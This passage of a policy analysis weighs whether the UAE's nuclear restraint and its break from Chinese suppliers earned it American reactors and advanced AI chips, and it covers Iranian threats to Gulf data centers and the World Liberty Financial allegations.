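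In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). The Guard has an interest in exaggerating its success, and the hub was in a region where AWS already had heavy damage.

These were ordinary cloud facilities, but Iran has threatened the AI campus too. In April 2026, its armed forces released a video showing a map of what they said was the Stargate UAE site, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

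The latest threat came on 30 November, when Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told CNN that Iran would attack data centers in the region if the United States struck it again. "The heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet," he said, as quoted by Cook (2026) in *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*. Landymore (2026), in *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers*, quotes a more specific line from the interview: "This time we will also target artificial intelligence data centers." The word "also" suggests that Iran sees these data centers as an addition to its earlier targets.

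Threats can interrupt supply even without an attack, because companies can decide to go elsewhere. The Journal reported in September that OpenAI, which had planned to take a fifth of the campus's eventual capacity, had still not signed a lease. Its sources said the deal appeared to have stalled, though OpenAI told Reuters that month that it was making "good progress on the infrastructure". The delay is only weak evidence that the war has deterred OpenAI, because price or financing could also explain it. If OpenAI did withdraw, G42 would still have the buildings and the right to buy chips, but it would need another customer to help pay for them.

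### Whether American computing attracts attacks

Iran's explanation of its attacks is the best evidence that hosting American computing makes the UAE a target. The Revolutionary Guard said it attacked Amazon because the company supported the American military. Rezaei's reasoning is broader and more worrying for Abu Dhabi. He wants to hurt American investors, so a data center would be a target whether or not it did military work. Iran can also reach the Gulf with cheap drones far more easily than it can bomb Virginia. By this reasoning, the more American equipment Abu Dhabi hosts, the more reason Iran has to attack it.

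However, the UAE would almost certainly have been attacked even without the chip deal. Iran attacked it for other reasons and hit other kinds of site. Iranian missiles and drones fell on Gulf states that host American forces, and Al Dhafra was a military target before anyone planned an AI campus beside it. Militants attacked Barakah, which houses no American computing. AWS opened its UAE region in 2022, three years before the AI partnership, and Bahrain's data centers were attacked although Bahrain has no comparable campus.

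The campus probably affects where Iran aims within the UAE more than whether it attacks the country. That could change if American troops left and the data centers stayed. It could also change in a crisis in which Iran wanted to punish Washington without killing soldiers, because a building with few people and many expensive chips would be an attractive target. Rezaei may be bluffing, but the damage to AWS makes the threat credible.

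Iran might expect less political backlash for destroying servers than for endangering Barakah. An attack on a reactor can spread radiation across borders, and within weeks of the strike on Barakah four Arab governments had called for a meeting of the IAEA's board. No equivalent agency covers data centers, and an attack on one mainly alarms its owner, customers and insurers.

Most of the campus has not been built, so the UAE can still reduce the danger to it. According to Reuters, the plans under discussion include drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. Officials are also considering underground buildings, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The first phase is likely to stay where it is, with added protection. Spreading the later phases across the country would make it harder for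 one attack to disable the whole project, but the auditors who check on American chips would have many more places to inspect.

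## Whether restraint bought the access

Emirati officials say their country's restraint is a reason for Washington to trust it with reactors and chips. They may be right, but the UAE might have received them anyway because it is a rich customer that hosts American forces. The best available evidence comes from countries that refused similar terms and from the reasons American officials gave for their decisions.

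Restraint could have been necessary for access without being enough on its own. If Washington would have turned away a less restrained UAE, then restraint was necessary, however much money and military help the UAE also provided.

### How other partners answered the same request

After the UAE deal, the U.S. National Security Council debated whether to require every partner country to accept the same ban on enrichment and reprocessing, according to *U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation* (2020), a report by GAO, the congressional watchdog. It decided to seek the ban case by case, and the Obama administration announced that policy in December 2013.

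Kerr and Nikitin list 11 other partners that signed new agreements after the UAE did and had them in force by September 2025. Only Taiwan's agreement contains a binding ban. The United States does not recognize Taiwan as a state, so no state it recognizes has followed the UAE.

| Partner | Promise on enrichment | What it received |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UAE, 2009 | Binding ban | First agreement, for 30 years |
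| Taiwan, 2013 | Binding ban | Renewal with no end date |
| Vietnam, 2014 | Statement of intent | First agreement, for 30 years |
| Jordan | Refused the ban | No agreement by September 2025 |
| South Korea, 2015 | No ban; enrichment below 20 percent possible if a joint commission agreed | Renewal for 20 years; American support for enrichment in 2025 |

Taiwan had little to bargain with. American companies had supplied all its reactors, and the United States supplied all their fuel, according to testimony in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Section 123* (2015), the record of a January 2014 hearing. Taiwan's safeguards arrangement with the IAEA also depended on its agreement with Washington, so if that agreement ended, it would lose any nuclear trade that required safeguards, whoever the supplier was. Taiwan already had a policy against enrichment and reprocessing, so it made the policy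 binding and kept the supply it had.

Washington accepted much less from Vietnam. In the preamble to its agreement, Vietnam states that it intends to buy fuel on international markets instead of acquiring sensitive technology. The UAE had made a similar promise in its 2008 white paper, before it agreed to the binding ban. Senator Bob Corker, the committee's senior Republican, asked in a written statement why a country willing to buy its fuel abroad would not commit itself legally.

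Thomas Countryman, the State Department's senior nonproliferation official, told the committee that many countries would rather go without an American agreement than renounce a theoretical right forever. Daniel Poneman, the deputy energy secretary, thought asking could even backfire. Foreign officials had complained to him that nobody in their countries wanted to enrich uranium until Washington raised the subject. In Vietnam, he preferred to use American leverage to remove the highly enriched uranium already there, and the United States did remove it. Vietnam also brought an Additional Protocol into force after the negotiations began.

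Jordan refused the ban on enrichment and did not get an agreement. It has uranium deposits and did not want to rule out enriching the uranium later, according to The National's *Jordan’s nuclear chief says kingdom keen on deal with US*. Washington insisted that Jordan follow the UAE's example. The Stimson Center quotes Howard Berman's explanation that "the more states that forswear enrichment, the safer the whole region".

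Jordan went without American cooperation because it refused the ban, but Russia still agreed to build it two reactors for $10 billion. In an interview for the Associated Press' *Jordan eager to reach nuke deal with US*, the head of Jordan's nuclear commission put the chance of completing both at 70 to 75 percent and admitted that the financing was unsettled. Global Construction Review's *Jordan scraps 10bn Russian nuclear scheme* reports that Jordan canceled the plan in 2018 because the Russian side wanted to use commercial loans, which Jordan considered too expensive. Jordan lacked the kind of money that Abu Dhabi lent for Barakah, and accepting the ban would not have provided it.

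### South Korea's late reward

South Korea already had a large nuclear industry when it renegotiated its agreement in 2015. Kim (2026) reports in *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case* that South Korea asked for advance consent to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, and the United States refused. The new agreement allowed enrichment below 20 percent if a high-level commission of the two governments approved it. The United States opposed using that option for the next decade.

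President Trump reversed this position after meeting President Lee Jae Myung in October 2025. The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump's Meeting* (2025) says the United States supports "the process that will lead to" South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful uses. The United States also approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered attack submarines. In the same package, South Korea promised to invest $350 billion in the United States.

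South Korea wanted enrichment so that it could offer fuel with the reactors it exports, which it said would also help its American partners (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing*). Washington also needed Korean builders. In October 2026, the Commerce Department outlined a $120 billion plan for eight reactors in the United States, two of them the Korean model used at Barakah (World Nuclear News, *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units*, 2026). That month, an American official in Seoul described Korean companies as almost mandatory partners in nuclear expansion (Park, *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*, 2026).

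South Korea has yet to receive what it was promised. Formal talks on carrying out the summit agreements began in June 2026. In July, Yoo Shin-mo (2026), a diplomatic correspondent for the South Korean news site Newspim, reported that progress on enrichment and reprocessing was much slower than expected. Washington does not plan to transfer its enrichment technology. After the Saudi agreement, The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) complained that Washington was treating an established nuclear partner worse than a newcomer.

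South Korea's experience counts against the idea that giving up a capability earns access. It went without enrichment for decades, but American policy changed only when the country had money and an industry that the United States needed. A government deciding whether to copy the UAE could reasonably conclude that it should avoid renouncing capabilities and offer something the United States needs.

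### What the UAE could have had without the ban

Washington accepted a statement of intent from Vietnam, so it might have accepted one from the UAE. It nearly did, since neither version of the agreement drafted under the Bush administration contained the ban.

Critics in Congress wanted more, but they would have struggled to block the agreement because the president could have vetoed a resolution of disapproval. The Obama administration chose to add the ban in Article 7, so the UAE probably had to accept it to get Obama's approval. The UAE might have had an agreement without the ban if the Bush administration had completed one.

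The UAE's earlier promise is harder to dismiss as a reason it gained access. Both early versions of the agreement came after the UAE voluntarily announced that it would not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Without that announcement, members of Congress who already worried about Iranian front companies in Dubai would have had a much stronger case for delay.

Washington made its demand of Jordan after the UAE had accepted the ban, so Jordan's experience is weak evidence that the UAE needed to accept it. The UAE had set a precedent, and the equal-terms clause gave Washington a reason to hold the UAE's neighbors to the same ban. If the UAE had refused in 2009, American officials might have asked less of Jordan.

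Saudi Arabia is a better comparison, since it is also rich and relies on American protection against Iran. It refused both the ban and the Additional Protocol, which helped delay an American agreement until 2026, so the UAE's restraint probably got it access years earlier.

American officials also described the UAE's concession as easy. Poneman told the Senate committee that the Emiratis "did not care" about enrichment but cared a lot about setting a good example. The UAE may also have wanted to protect its defense ties with Washington. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (August 2012) suggested that Saudi Arabia, like the UAE, might accommodate Washington on enrichment for that reason. If so, the alliance led to both the restraint and the access, which makes it difficult to credit the access to either the alliance or the restraint alone.

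The UAE could also have bought reactors without an American agreement. It needed one for Barakah because the design was partly American, as The National's *How US conditions on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal* (2026) points out. But France had its own nuclear agreement with the UAE, and the French company Areva was a finalist for the contract. The press reported that the Korean bid was about $20 billion, 30 percent lower than Areva's. If so, Areva wanted nearly $29 billion, and American consent saved the UAE almost $9 billion. Consent might have been worth more, because without a Korean competitor, Areva could have raised its price.

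### Why Washington released the chips

Many countries can buy Nvidia's best chips without giving up anything. According to the Federal Register, as of July 2026 the Commerce Department was enforcing its main license requirement only for destinations in certain country groups, for the UAE, and for companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo. Brazil is in none of those groups. It enriches uranium and has no Additional Protocol, yet a Brazilian company can import the chips without a license.

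Nuclear restraint is therefore not a general condition for getting chips. The UAE faced more obstacles because it was on the missile-technology list and did business with China. Several reasons could explain why Washington removed those obstacles, and the dates help to tell them apart.

| Possible reason | May 2025: partnership announced | November 2025: G42's first approval | July 2026: license requirement lifted |
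| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Break with Chinese hardware | Already under way | Already under way | Not mentioned in the rule |
| Security rules for chips | Promised | Condition of the approval | No longer required |
| Investment in the United States | Pledged in March | Reportedly affected the timing | Cited in the rule |
| Help in the Iran war | War had not begun | War had not begun | Cited in the rule |
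| Business with the Trump family | USD1 deal announced two weeks earlier | Deal already made | Not mentioned in the rule |

The security conditions are the most plausible explanation for G42's first approval, because the Commerce Department attached them to that approval. Humain, then six months old, received an equal allowance under similar conditions.

Washington dropped those conditions when it lifted the license requirement eight months later, so they cannot explain why the requirement was lifted. The department praises the UAE's wider system of export controls in the rule, and says an American export control officer works there with the authorities. This is evidence that trust mattered, but the department lists it after the two countries' military and commercial ties and does not mention the 2009 nuclear agreement.

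### Money promised and money matched

In March 2025, the UAE pledged $1.4 trillion over ten years, or $140 billion a year, which is about a quarter of its annual economic output. Much of the money would probably have to come from assets its sovereign wealth funds already own, and some may be investments they would have made anyway.

In the July rule, the Commerce Department values the UAE's foreign direct investment in the United States at "over $1 trillion". That looks far too high for direct investment, which normally means owning at least a tenth of a business. Japan, usually the largest direct investor in the United States, has invested only about $800 billion there. The department may have included shares and bonds, or money that the UAE has promised but not yet invested.

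The UAE has also committed to match its AI projects with investments in American AI infrastructure, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, which cites the Commerce Department. The reported plan for 500,000 chips a year would cost $25 billion a year at roughly $50,000 per chip. Matching that would take less than a fifth of the yearly pledge, and the UAE might be able to count the same money towards both the match and the pledge.

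Investment probably affected the timing of the 2025 licenses, but the July rule does not make access depend on further spending. The investments may also earn a profit, so they are closer to an ordinary commercial exchange than to giving up a capability.

### The war and the Indian precedent

The war with Iran best explains why the UAE's treatment improved in July 2026. The Commerce Department says in the rule that the UAE "played a key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the campaign, but does not describe that role. The department issued the rule a little over four months after the fighting began. G42 received its first approval before the war, so the war can explain only the later, more generous terms.

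Emirati officials used their military partnership as an argument. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Jerusalem Post, they approached the White House directly after the war began and cited India, which gained better trade treatment after becoming a major defense partner in 2016. The United States had given the UAE the same status in September 2024.

India is a surprising model for a country known for nuclear restraint. It has nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT, but Washington agreed in 2008 to supply it with civil nuclear technology and consented to India reprocessing American material in safeguarded plants. Three days before the war began, Al Otaiba had compared the UAE's chip safeguards with its gold-standard nuclear agreement. Once officials could cite a wartime contribution, they apparently preferred the example of India, a partner that had kept its capability.

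Critics doubt that the UAE's help in a war is a good reason to send it chips. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Journal that being a great partner against Iran did not prove that the UAE could keep a data center secure.

### American companies and Chinese competition

The campus offered American companies land, electricity and customers, and Freifeld notes that the July rule creates revenue opportunities for them. Their interest helps explain why Washington wanted large data centers there, but they could have run those data centers without G42 owning any chips.

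Electricity indirectly links the two bargains. The Barakah nuclear plant's output makes it easier to supply an enormous data center. If nuclear restraint brought the reactors sooner, it also helped the UAE offer American AI companies the power they needed. But the UAE has natural gas and solar power too, so it could probably have hosted a large campus without Barakah.

US competition with China both hurt and helped the UAE. Washington withheld chips because it feared that China would gain access to them, but it also feared that Gulf states denied American chips would turn to Chinese suppliers. G42 could offer to give up Huawei only because it had been a Huawei customer. The break with China is therefore the closest thing in the AI deal to restraint traded for access. A country with no Chinese equipment would have had nothing comparable to offer, although it might not have faced the restrictions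 either.

### The World Liberty allegations

Some Democrats in Congress suspect that business with the president's family influenced the chip decisions. World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company affiliated with the Trump family, issues USD1, a digital token it promises to exchange for one dollar. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company, used USD1 to make a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. World Liberty announced the arrangement on 1 May 2025, two weeks before the presidents attended the campus unveiling.

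An issuer of such tokens can invest the dollars it receives and keep the interest. At 4 percent, $2 billion would earn about $80 million a year while the tokens remained in circulation.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the July rule "corrupt". She also said, according to CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), that Sheikh Tahnoun, the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX, had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty. Citing the president's financial disclosure, she said he had made $263 million in connection with that deal.

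Warren asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, to testify about the rule. She and other Senate Democrats called for hearings on whether UAE-linked investments in World Liberty had affected decisions on chips, arms sales and other policies. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove of California said the arrangement "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme".

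The White House has denied any conflict of interest, and CNBC's report includes no response from MGX, G42 or World Liberty. CNBC found no evidence in the rule that the financial dealings had influenced the department. That doesn't rule out influence, because officials would be unlikely to record an improper motive in a public regulation.

Under the rule, though, MGX is the only company whose license applications the department promises to review favorably. This could be a favor, but MGX also invests in OpenAI and Anthropic, so there is an ordinary commercial explanation. G42's license-free access is more valuable, and it could also be a favor, since Sheikh Tahnoun chairs both companies.

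The president's family had a financial interest in good relations with Sheikh Tahnoun, but the known facts do not establish that an official changed a chip decision because of it. Military cooperation, investment and American corporate demand could explain the same decisions. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027 and could subpoena the department's records, which would be much better evidence than the timing alone.

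### The case that restraint was necessary

The best argument that restraint bought the access is that G42 gave up the Chinese ties Washington had objected to. Washington held back Nvidia's best chips in late 2023 because of Chinese links, and approved G42's purchase only after the company had broken with its Chinese suppliers.

In 2023 the UAE was already rich and hosted American forces, yet Washington still held back on selling chips to G42. American officials would have found it much harder to defend the sale of 35,000 advanced chips to a company with many Huawei servers, even one that promised large investments. On this argument, the break with China made G42 eligible, and the other benefits persuaded Washington to approve the sale.

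The main weakness in the case that restraint bought the access is that the US administration changed between the refusal and the approval. The Biden administration had restricted the chips, and the Trump administration was more willing to sell them across the Gulf. G42 might have received some under Trump without cutting its Chinese ties, perhaps with stricter conditions or through an American operator. I still think G42 probably had to cut those ties to own so many chips in 2025, because even officials who favored the deal remained concerned about China.

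The nuclear record may have helped in a less direct way. In 2009, some members of Congress doubted the UAE's export controls. In 2026, the Commerce Department called the UAE a regional leader in controlling sensitive trade, including nuclear technology. If the UAE had hidden nuclear work or misused American equipment in the meantime, it would surely have had more trouble getting chips.

That argument supports the value of keeping promises, but not necessarily of renouncing enrichment. South Korea has long used American nuclear technology without a permanent ban on enrichment in its agreement, and it can buy advanced chips without a license. The UAE might have built the same trust by running Barakah safely, admitting inspectors and enforcing its export laws, while keeping a legal right to enrich that it never used.

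### What the evidence cannot separate

Too few countries have accepted these terms for a comparison to isolate the effect of restraint. The UAE and Taiwan are the only partners with the nuclear ban, and Taiwan was protecting supplies it already had. No other country has made quite the same combination of promises about chips, investment and military cooperation as the UAE. Comparing countries can rule out some explanations for a particular decision, but it cannot show how much each factor contributed to the final result.

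The UAE also chose restraint partly because it wanted closer relations with the United States. Those relations brought arms sales, investment and access to officials, each of which could have helped it get chips. Years later, an official who trusted the UAE because of its nuclear policy might honestly attribute that trust to a strong partnership, and that account would not show how much the original concession had mattered.

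The unpublished "joint commitments" of May 2025 might show whether Washington required a lasting break with Huawei or merely welcomed one. Internal license reviews might record which objections officials raised and what resolved them. If an official recommended refusing licenses until G42 scrapped its Chinese servers, that would be much stronger evidence that restraint bought the access than the public statements are.

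G42's April 2027 deadline to become an American company offers a further test. If G42 misses it and loses its approval, Washington will have shown that it is willing to withhold chips over a concession it requested. If G42 misses it but keeps its access because of the war or its investments, the concession was not necessary.
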